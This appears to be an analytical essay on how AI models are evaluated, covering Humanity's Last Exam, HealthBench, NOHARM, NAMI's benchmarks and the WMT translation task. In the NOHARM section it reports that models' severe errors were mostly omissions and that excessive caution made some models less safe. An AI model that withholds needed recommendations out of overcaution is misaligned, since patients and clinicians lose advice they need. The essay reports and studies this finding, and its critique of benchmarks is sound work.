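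Even careful authors could produce a rate like that. If all the disputed answer keys were wrong, and reviewers later rejected good and bad questions equally often, then about 2,000 of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter had wrong keys. That is under 3% of the 70,000 attempts. This comparison is rough because many attempts were repeats, but most academics would accept a 3% error rate in a first draft.

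FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, found a higher error rate in 2025. It used human reviewers and AI-backed analysis to compare the answers to biology and chemistry questions with the published literature. About 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

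The organisers responded with their own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if they counted a question as faulty whenever a single expert dissented. They object to that way of counting because in several cases only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer. They also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. They add that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the options offered, whereas outside reviewers had looked for sources to support an answer of their own.

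The objection to counting single dissents is sound. If every answer were right and each of three reviewers independently misjudged 5% of them, at least one reviewer would still object to 14% of the questions. The argument about unpublished experiments is less convincing, because the organisers describe every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an answer that only its author can confirm does not meet that standard. Their preferred procedure also lets authors defend their own questions, and authors have credit at stake. Whichever count is better, nearly one in five answers in these subjects is open to dispute.

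The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined all 2,500 questions. It was done at Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with the others on the test. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to show where they consistently disagreed with the answer key. Alibaba's reviewers made the final decision and confirmed 668 questions without changes. Two independent teams of specialists then proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and 1,143 were revised. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

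More than 668 questions may have been sound to begin with, because some revisions corrected only the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. The "uncertain" label also often reflects the limits of the audit. The team tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where specialists can check an answer objectively. It labelled questions uncertain if they came from subjects where answers are harder to check.

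Many of the errors were real, though. One question concerned a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the larger model accepts a word if the two models are identical. The answer key had "less than always", on the grounds that computer chips introduce tiny rounding differences, but in theory the larger model always accepts. A chemistry question used incorrect molecular masses, which made its figures inconsistent.

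Zhai and colleagues then reran the models on the text-only questions. "Altered questions" in the table are those whose wording or answer the auditors had changed. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Altered questions, original | Altered questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
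| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

They put the average gain at 7 to 10 points, although DeepSeek V3.2 gained 11.5. No model overtook another, so the original test's ranking of these models still holds. The gaps did change, with Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 falling from five points to less than two. Qwen3-Max gained less than the average, so there is no sign that Alibaba's auditors favoured their own company's model.

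For most models in the table, the gain on the whole test is about 26% of the gain on the altered questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the auditors changed the wording or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. This is well above the organisers' 15.4%, but the two figures count different things, because some of the changes only repaired notation.

After correction, every model did better on the altered questions than on the test as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52.5% on them and 43.3% overall. A difficulty filter would produce this pattern, because it admits a sound question only if models fail it but can admit an easy question whose answer key is wrong. Once someone fixed the keys, models could solve many of the wrongly keyed questions.

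Some of the gain may also come from how the questions were corrected. The auditors used models to spot suspect questions and suggest repairs, so the new answer keys may favour the answers models tend to give. Specialists had the final say, but they knew what the models had answered. Having other specialists rework a sample of the altered questions without seeing any model's answers would help show how much of the gain is genuine.

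### Scores from the launch to late 2026

At launch, scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 8.5% for DeepSeek R1. The organisers acknowledge that the scores are low partly by design, and they had used four of the five models they reported to filter out questions that models could already answer. DeepSeek R1 was not part of the filter and took only the text questions, but it scored almost as low, so the questions were hard for other models too. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%.

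Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but on 12 February 2026 the best score was still 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 55.5% on the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

These scores show the trend, but they were not all measured the same way. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 questions without images, takes one answer per question and has another model compare it with the answer key. Other testers include the images or let models use tools such as web search. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says people often mix up scores for the full test and the text-only part. A model's score with tools also measures something different, because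 the exam's question writers tried to write questions that a quick search would not answer.

If 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%. Live Science reports that human experts score higher, around 90%, in their own fields. Both figures can be right only if the experts answered a selection of questions with fewer wrong answers in the key, or if many of the disputed answers are correct.

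The best models still score some way below 85%, but wrong answer keys already account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes. Claude Fable 5 missed 44.5% of the questions, and if it never gave the same wrong answer as the key, about a third of those misses were due to errors in the key. For a model that scored 75%, the share would be over 60%, so anyone studying its mistakes would mostly be looking at errors in the key.

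The test can still distinguish a model that scores 30% from one that scores 55%, and it shows large improvements between model generations, but it cannot rank the leaders. In August, Claude Opus 5 was second with 54.9%, about 13 questions behind Claude Fable 5, while each score has a margin of error of roughly two points. Newer models may also have seen the published questions in training, so the *Nature* paper separately lists models released after the test.

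The organisers say a high score would show expert-level performance on academic questions with definite answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research autonomously. Researchers at Google have raised another concern, that hard questions show the best a model can do but don't show how often it fails at easy things. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 models simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed four times out of four on a family of related tasks. Much of that fall is to be expected, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success each time would succeed four times in a row only 89% of the time, but a user who relies on a model for four such tasks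 would still run into the failures.

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original test in its overall index on 27 October 2026 and now lists it among its older evaluations. The replacement, HLE-Diamond, is a refined selection of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. If the selection has removed most of the wrong answer keys, strong models will have more room to improve. The smaller set also has a wider margin of error, about three points either way for a model that scores 50%, compared with two on the 2,158 questions that Artificial Analysis used before. The exam's organisers plan their own successor, HLE-Rolling, which they intend to update regularly with corrections and new questions.

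## Physicians as evaluators: a laboratory's benchmark and an academic audit

The format of Humanity's Last Exam works only for questions with one short, correct answer, and few of the questions patients and doctors ask have one. Physicians who test AI models therefore write rubrics or rate how much harm a bad answer could do. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians to write rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark it released in May 2025. ARISE, a network of clinical AI researchers at Stanford and Harvard, used harm ratings in NOHARM, an audit that first appeared as a preprint in late 2025.

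### How HealthBench scores an answer

The physicians practised in 60 countries, and each of the 5,000 conversations has its own rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later medical benchmark, reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total. The criteria add points for good content or subtract them for bad content, and they cover accuracy, completeness, communication, use of context and instruction following.

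GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, applies the rubrics. It reads the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. After it has done this for every criterion, a program works out the score:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks which painkiller to use for a headache. A model replies: "Avoid ibuprofen, because it raises your risk of bleeding. Paracetamol or aspirin would be safer." A small invented rubric might score this reply as follows:

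| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen because of bleeding | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Says that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care | +7 | No | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends aspirin | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The reply earns 7 of a possible 20 points, or 35%. If it hadn't mentioned aspirin, it would have scored 13, or 65%. A pharmacist would call the reply unsafe because aspirin makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin, but the points for good advice outweigh the penalty. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that sets a threshold for how many criteria an answer must cover, calls HealthBench's scoring "compensatory" for this reason.

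### The grader and the physicians

OpenAI's case for automatic grading depends on a large set of physicians' verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed all 60,896 of them, from 186 of the 262 physicians. Typically two physicians had judged whether the same answer met the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Together, these two rates give a kappa a little under 0.4.

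OpenAI measured GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians using macro-F1. An F1 score for "met" is high only if the grader finds most of the cases that physicians marked as met and rarely adds others. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "not met", so a grader can't do well by passing everything. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Marking a random 77% of cases as met would score about 0.5, so GPT-4.1 was roughly two-fifths of the way from random marking to perfect agreement. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 answers and got 0.707.

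GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, so OpenAI can fairly say that its grader is about as good as a second physician. But this is a modest standard, because agreement between physicians is low. The published comparison also covers only 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* used rubrics in which 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation. GPT-4.1 may well grade these more reliably, because they tend to name a particular fact to look for, but the comparison doesn't test that.

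Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they are, account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case or on chance. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant information, while real uncertainty in the medical evidence made no difference. OpenAI could therefore improve agreement slightly by adding detail to the conversations. However, missing information explains only about 3% of the variation, and the added detail would make the conversations less like those of actual patients, who often leave things out.

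### Errors that a rubric does not anticipate

A rubric can only catch the mistakes its author thought of. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They took answers from OpenAI's o3, had another model plant a single clinical error in each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, and scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers read a sample, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

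On HealthBench, the original and altered answers most often got the same score. Counting a tie as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one example, introducing a hundredfold overdose did not change the score. The invented warfarin rubric has the same weakness because none of its four criteria mentions a dose. The better reply would still have scored 65% if it had given the daily limit for paracetamol as 40 grams instead of 4. Dosage errors were among those that rubrics caught least often, although the reviewers had no doubt that they mattered.

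This experiment shows that a high HealthBench score is compatible with dangerous mistakes. It doesn't show how often models make such mistakes, since a model planted them and nobody had checked that o3's original answers were correct. Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against web searches. In pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this method flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers. A physician would still have to work out which flags were right.

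*GAPS* (2025), which builds its rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, also criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for weighting one criterion above another and for not linking its criteria to graded medical evidence. This objection is strongest where good guidelines exist. But guidelines rarely settle questions such as how to word a warning for a frightened patient, and for those a physician's judgement may be the best evidence available.

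Longer answers also tend to score better, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, trained an open model on medical material, and its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. After they adjusted for length, the gain shrank from 9.9 points to 4.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that answers written by doctors without AI help scored lowest of all. Length may also help to explain this result, because physicians are used to writing briefly, which is a disadvantage under a rubric with ten or more items.

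### Later versions and scores

HealthBench scores rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. On a harder subset of the conversations, GPT-4o scored zero and o3 scored 31.6%.

In April 2026 OpenAI published a successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians instead of patients. OpenAI selected its 525 conversations from 15,079 that physicians had held with AI models, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system tested on the benchmark. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the official score now adjusts for answer length, which meets one of the objections to the original. The best result in OpenAI's paper was 59.0%, for its own ChatGPT for Clinicians.

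OpenAI launched that product and the benchmark together. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI also said GPT-5.4 had beaten doctors who had unlimited time and web access. The result may be sound, but OpenAI selected the conversations, commissioned the rubrics and set the scoring rules for a test it then used to introduce a product.

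The new rubrics are also much shorter, with about two criteria per conversation, which leaves even more room for unanticipated errors. When Farrow and colleagues repeated their experiment on HealthBench Professional, the scores distinguished original from altered answers hardly better than chance.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, found a further problem in how the criteria award points. Many give full marks for "at least one of the following", so an answer that mentions one of four useful things earns as much as one that mentions all four. When they split these criteria into separate items and graded the same answers again, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the grader and the model. Splitting criteria that demanded "all of the following" raised scores, because it allowed partial credit. The physicians may have meant what they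 wrote, so neither way of scoring is simply correct. But the six models in the study stayed in the same order, which suggests that the benchmark is better at ranking models than at measuring how good each one is.

### NOHARM rates each action

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) starts from the consequences for a patient. It draws on 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Three physicians went through the recent ones and picked 149 that were detailed and clinically significant. Specialists reviewed these, and any one of them could veto a case. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. The researchers altered details to protect patients' privacy, and in 61% of cases they made small changes to the specialist's recommendations or filled in missing information.

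Eight AI models then proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a blood test or starting a course of steroids. After the researchers merged duplicates, 4,249 actions remained. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale without seeing each other's ratings, which gave 12,747 ratings. They considered both the harm of taking a wrong action (an error of commission) and the harm of leaving out a right one (an error of omission). An error counted as severe only if all three physicians called it severe, so the severe-harm figures are conservative in that respect.

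The three raters were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time on the actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate, compared with about 19% for raters choosing at random. This agreement looks far better than HealthBench's, but it excludes actions of uncertain value, which physicians presumably argue about most.

In the first version of the study, the researchers gave a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25, and scored each case like this:

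safety = 1 − (total weight of errors, up to 25) / 25

A plan with one moderate and two mild errors has a total weight of 7 and scores 72%. A plan with one severe error scores zero, whatever else it gets right. If three physicians agreed that recommending aspirin to the patient on warfarin was severely harmful, the reply that earned 35% under the HealthBench rubric would earn nothing here. NOHARM shares one weakness with HealthBench, though. Its raters could only judge actions on the list, so a model that recommended a dangerous action not listed would probably not lose points for it.

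### How often models could cause severe harm

Wu and colleagues tested 31 models in the first version. The worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 8.7%. They also scored an imaginary adviser who reassured every patient and recommended nothing, which led to a severe error in about 29% of cases. They conclude that doing nothing caused more harm than any model. This is true of the share of cases with a severe error, but not of the number of severe errors, since the two weakest models each made about 40 across the 100 cases and the do-nothing adviser made 29.

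Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. The test's design explains part of this, since choosing actions from the list at random would still have produced a share of 63.9%. But models do seem to lean towards omission, and excessive caution made some of them less safe. GPT-5 recommended relatively little, and its safety score improved when the researchers told it to recommend more, but the same instruction worsened the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot.

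The paper reports a narrow margin for the 22.2% figure, from 21.6% to 22.8%, which reflects repeated runs on the same 100 cases. With a different 100 patients, the result could easily have been eight points higher or lower. The cases also came from doctors who were unsure enough to consult a specialist, so the rate does not apply to medical questions in general.

High scores on other tests did not guarantee safety. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, explained less than 40% of the variation in safety between models, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam had no significant relationship with safety.

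The current version of the paper, from mid-2026, covers newer models and finds the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions account for more than 80% of the severe errors. The best model's rate is about a third of what it was half a year earlier, but the two versions' rates aren't directly comparable. The rate for doing nothing also rose, from about 29% to 37%, so the test itself must have changed. As a fraction of the rate for doing nothing, the best model's rate still fell from nearly a third to less than a tenth, which suggests that much of the improvement is real.

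The press has mixed up the versions of the study. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (Lazarus, 2026) reports on a July 2026 round that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but gives the older figure of 76.6% as the share of omissions. The article also mentions 1,100 real cases, but the study still has 100 original cases. The larger number probably includes altered versions of them, which the researchers used to test how easily a change in the details leads a model to make mistakes.

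### Physicians with and without AI

For the first version, ten internal medicine physicians worked through 30 of the cases, using web searches and medical references but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians on safety, and the physicians scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The researchers picked the best of 31 models after seeing the results, which slightly inflates its lead. The physicians were also generalists answering questions that generalists had sent to specialists. The comparison is useful for a clinic that can't get a specialist's opinion, but it doesn't show that a model could replace the specialist.

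A larger randomised experiment in the current version comes closer to how doctors use these tools. It assigned 101 physicians to different kinds of help, including GPT-5.4. Lazarus reports that doctors with AI gave better care than those without it, although "care" means written answers about a case. Physicians who consulted the AI sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, and those who sent more didn't score better.

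The researchers also calculated that if physicians had added all the AI's recommendations to their own answers, the combined answers would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 did on its own as the physicians used it. The physicians must therefore have thought of useful actions that the AI missed, which is a better argument for keeping them involved than any comparison of averages.

### What each arrangement can offer

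The same profession supplied the judgement for both projects, but under very different terms:

| | HealthBench | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the cases | OpenAI, with physicians it recruited | Physician researchers, from Stanford's consultations |
| Who paid | OpenAI | Public agencies, foundations and Stanford grants |
| Who controls the data | OpenAI, which published the conversations and rubrics | The researchers, who hold some cases back |
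| Were the sponsor's models tested? | Yes | No sponsor sells a model, though one author consults for Google DeepMind |
| What a score means | How far answers meet physicians' criteria | How much harm the advice could do if someone followed it |

A laboratory's best argument for commissioning this work is scale. Physicians write each criterion once, and a model can then apply it to any number of new systems at little cost. HealthBench's physicians covered 49 languages and 26 specialties, whereas NOHARM draws on ten specialties in a single American health system. OpenAI also released the material for free. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the Stanford researcher Nigam Shah, later a co-author of NOHARM, called the open dataset a "great first step" and planned to use it in his own group's evaluations. *Does the Citation Matter?* used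 HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI summaries, which had no obvious benefit for OpenAI's own products. The release also made most of the criticism of HealthBench possible, because outsiders could repeat the grading and analyze the rubrics.

Anyone can train a model on an open benchmark. Developers already use rubric scores to train models, and Farrow and colleagues cite work in which this training made answers more complete but less factual. NOHARM's researchers keep some cases private to guard against training on the test, and so far models' scores on the public and private cases are correlated.

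*MDIA* raises the more obvious objection that a company selling models has a conflict of interest when it also supplies the benchmark. The conflict does not make HealthBench's results false, and its rubrics have penalised OpenAI's older models heavily. But HealthBench only measures how models do on the conversations OpenAI chose to test. NOHARM's researchers had no product of their own to test, and they paid for their own use of the models. But of seven companies they asked for access to clinical AI products, only two had an interface suitable for automated testing.

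Academic control didn't keep NOHARM out of commercial disputes. In the July round, an assistant from Doximity, a professional network for doctors, came first. Daniel Nadler, who runs its competitor OpenEvidence, told Lazarus that a rigorous study would not allow "re-tests" and pointed out that the study had not been peer reviewed. According to the paper, which prints both results, one company asked for a second test because its system had been in the middle of an update. Printing both is honest, but a second attempt still gives a product a better chance of a high score. In October Doximity's chief medical officer advertised the ranking in a blog post, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026). Developers can now submit their own systems to ARISE's public *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, so ARISE will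 have to write firm rules on repeat tests.

Neither project observed patient outcomes. NOHARM comes closer to clinical practice because it starts from real consultations and estimates what would happen if someone acted on the advice. But a doctor might notice an error, or a patient might ignore the advice, so researchers would have to follow patients over time to learn how many people AI advice helps or harms. *MDIA* similarly treats HealthBench Professional scores as technical evidence, not as a substitute for clinician-led trials.

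### Medical societies and patient groups

Medical societies could run tests like these, but most have issued guidance instead. The American College of Radiology recognises imaging departments that follow its recommended practices for using AI, and the Radiological Society of North America holds contests for algorithms that read scans. Both efforts deal mainly with specialised imaging software. The American Psychiatric Association offers clinicians a framework for judging mental health apps. Such guidance can help a hospital or a therapist choose a product, but it doesn't show how often ChatGPT or Claude gives bad advice.

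The clearest move towards testing has come from a patient organisation, the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), the largest grassroots mental health organisation in the United States. In December 2025 it announced that it would develop benchmarks with the psychiatrist John Torous and his group at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The benchmarks are meant to show how AI tools respond when people look for information and support (NAMI, 2025). Becker's Behavioral Health's *NAMI, Beth Israel to partner on AI safety project for mental health* lists three areas, which are safety and crisis response, accuracy, and cultural relevance. NAMI has also promised never to endorse a product, which should make it harder for companies to advertise a good result.

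Two months earlier, Torous's group had set out plans for a testing platform in *MindBenchAI* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025). The NAMI project's main output in 2026 seems to be a list of five criteria, which GiveCare's unofficial wiki summarises in *NAMI AI Evaluation*. Under these criteria, a tool should recognise safety concerns, give accurate information, respond respectfully, avoid false claims about privacy and stay within appropriate bounds. NAMI does not appear to have published scores for any model yet.

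MentalHealthBench, which shares several authors with HealthBench, has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 criteria written by experts. A laboratory can evidently build such a test faster than a charity and a hospital department. People who have lived with mental illness may still notice things that clinicians overlook. For example, someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts needs to know who else could read the conversation, and a rubric about clinical quality could easily leave that out.

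## The Conference on Machine Translation: a scholarly community's yearly test

Researchers in machine translation have tested one another's systems every year since 2006 at the Conference on Machine Translation, whereas medical societies have mostly left the testing of AI models to others. The conference is abbreviated WMT because it was a workshop for its first ten years. It belongs to the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main learned society for research on language and computers. The conference's General Machine Translation task ranks systems by human judgments of their translations.

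### From fresh texts to a findings paper

The organisers keep to much the same calendar each year. In 2025 they released the source texts on 19 June and accepted translations until 3 July (WMT, 2025), and for 2026 they set both dates a day earlier (WMT, 2026). People judge the translations over the following weeks. The organisers present a findings paper in November. They also publish the texts, translations and judgements for anyone to reuse.

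New texts and a two-week window make it hard for a system to score well from memory. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the 2025 test used news from February of that year, social media posts from March and April, and a story an amateur writer posted online in April. The two Japanese stories were older, dating from 1938 and 1942.

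Translation systems had become so good that ordinary texts no longer showed which were better, so in 2025 the organisers began selecting difficult texts. They used a model that predicts, from the source text alone, how badly systems will translate it. They kept the hardest news, speech and social media texts, and removed garbled ones by hand. This method uses no answer keys, so it cannot collect items with wrong keys, as the difficulty filter behind Humanity's Last Exam could.

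### Models that nobody entered

The organisers enter most of the frontier models in the test themselves. In 2025, 36 teams entered systems, and the organisers added 24 more: 20 language models, an older translation model and three online translation services. They could do this through public interfaces, without the developers' permission. Kocmi and colleagues list the cost of translating the main test set with 14 of the language models. The total is about $411, including $251 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

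This gives the organisers a good deal of independence, although they see only what paying customers see. The models also ran under somewhat unequal conditions. All received the same plain instructions, which may have disadvantaged models trained on particular translation prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with reasoning on, while the organisers turned reasoning off in a Qwen model to prevent errors. The organisers say it is unclear how much reasoning contributed to Gemini's results.

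The distinction between frontier models and dedicated translation systems has since become less clear. All but one of the outside entries in 2025 used a language model in some way. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam harness for the 2026 round that has language models produce several translations of each passage and then vote on them in pairs.

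### Researchers, crowd workers and translators

In the early years, the teams that entered systems also supplied many of the judgements, by ranking several translations of the same sentence. This was cheap, but the judges were competitors and few of them were translators. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), which reuses WMT's archive, draws on such rankings from 2011 to 2016 and on "direct assessment" from 2017 to 2019, in which a judge scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100. Direct assessment is simple enough for crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online, and WMT came to rely on them for many languages.

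Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google tested that practice in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). They hired professional translators to judge again the output of the best English-to-German and Chinese-to-English systems from WMT's 2020 round, this time with the whole document in view. The translators marked each error and gave it a category and a severity, using a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A minor error usually added one point and a major error five, so a passage with one major and two minor errors would score 7. Lower scores were better.

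The professionals ranked the translations substantially differently. For English to German, they rated ten translations of the same texts, seven by machines and three by people. WMT's original ratings had put the human translations first, fourth and tenth, while the professionals put them first, second and third. The translation that had originally come last was a deliberate paraphrase, which kept the meaning but avoided the obvious wording as far as possible. The earlier judges had probably mistaken its unusual wording for inaccuracy.

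The professionals had also used a different method, which alone could have explained the change. But Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and professionals rate the same translations on the same simple scale. The crowd workers again put the paraphrase last and the professionals again put it third, so expertise made a difference even with the same method. Some automatic metrics also agreed with the professionals' error marking better than the crowd workers did.

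The study treats the professionals' verdicts as the truth, which arguably assumes its conclusion, and no independent measure of translation quality exists to test them against. The professionals' judgements are easier to check, however, because anyone who reads both languages can look at a marked error and decide whether it is one, whereas a score of 78 doesn't identify any errors to check. The study also covered only two language pairs, and only strong systems. Crowd workers can presumably still tell a good translation from gibberish. Expertise matters more when all the candidates are fluent and the remaining errors are subtle, as is now usual with frontier models.

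WMT has since moved most languages to Error Span Annotation (ESA), a cheaper method related to MQM. Annotators mark each error as minor or major, without categorizing it, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first makes them less likely to base the score on a vague impression.

### Who judged, and who paid

Different partners sponsored different language pairs in 2025. Microsoft's annotators judged translations from English into Chinese and Japanese, Charles University in Prague judged three pairs involving Czech, and an Icelandic research institute paid translators with 3 to 25 years of experience. For six pairs, the judges came from what the data company Toloka calls its paid expert crowd, bilingual people who had performed well on its platform. Kocmi and colleagues describe all the annotators as professional, but the word fits the Toloka group only loosely.

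Human translations finished first, or tied for first, in only six of the 15 pairs that had one. Sorting those pairs by type of judge gives a pattern much like the one from 2021:

| Judges in 2025 | Pairs with a human translation | Human translation first or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators and linguists | 6 | 5 |
| Toloka's paid expert crowd | 6 | 1 |
| Charles University linguists, researchers and students | 3 | 0 |

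This is weaker evidence than the 2021 experiment, because the groups judged different languages and different agencies produced the translations. The Russian human translation, which came tenth, may have been poor, since two AI graders also gave it the lowest average of the 13 they scored. Still, it matters who did the judging when WMT is cited as proof that machines now translate better than people.

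The correlation between annotators' scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. The Arabic figure is high partly because some systems were nearly useless and others were good, a difference that any two annotators would notice. The correlation was 0.23 for English to Chinese, where every judged system scored between 70 and 89. Two of the Czech pairs, like the regional languages in Singapore, had a single annotator, so agreement could not be measured.

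Another 15 language pairs had no human judges, including English to Hindi, Bengali, Persian, Turkish and Vietnamese. These languages have far more speakers than Icelandic, which has fewer than half a million but had judges because a local institution was willing to pay for them. For Marathi, the organisers had neither judges nor a human translation to compare with, and the automatic metrics agreed unusually poorly with one another. Some of the output that should have been in Marathi was partly or mostly Hindi.

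### The 2025 results

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs that people judged. It did at least as well as the human translation in 10 of the 15 pairs where there was one. The automatic ranking had a different winner, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small translation system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model. It came first automatically in every pair but one, including all those below, which show the average scores from human judges:

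| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 82.1 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 76.2 | 70.5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 89.2 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 87.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 78.5 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it to score well on two automatic metrics. One was a larger version of a metric in WMT's ranking, and the other used a different model with the same grading method. This training may explain why the system did so much better in automatic scoring than in human evaluation. It was still strong for its size, and was the best of the smaller open models in ten language pairs.

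The Arabic result shows that an automatic ranking can be badly wrong. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for Egyptian Arabic. Metrics that don't account for the target language will give high scores to fluent text in the wrong one. Frontier models also had trouble with this task, with Claude 4 scoring 55.7, well below GPT-4.1.

For translation into Maasai, Gemini scored highest with 9.8 points out of 100, just ahead of a translation agency's human translation at 9.6. Systems often produced Swahili instead. Because the human translation also scored so low and the judges hardly agreed with one another, the test probably failed as well as the models. These scores are therefore not good evidence that Gemini translates into Maasai as well as a person does.

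Automatic scores also decided which systems people judged, because the organisers had the resources for only about 18 to 21 per language pair. A good system that the metrics underrated could have been left out of the human evaluation.

### The 2026 round

WMT changed this in 2026. The organisers planned to have people judge every working system, and to save effort by sampling the weaker ones "less and less" as results came in. Annotators also used a new method for judging several translations at once, described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). The plan covered 23 language pairs, including some with Northern Sámi and with Ladin and Ligurian, two minority languages of Italy. The organisers also decided to collect fewer proprietary models and more open-weight ones, which suits researchers who want to study the models but makes WMT less informative about the frontier.

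The organisers released the human scores in August and September, and presented their findings in Budapest in November. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the released scores, which cover 48 systems and 23 annotation campaigns. Its figures are for 16 language pairs and are not the official ranking. Human translation from scratch came first, but only six of those pairs had any. The six include Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where people had already beaten the machines in 2025, so the result doesn't show that translators have regained ground.

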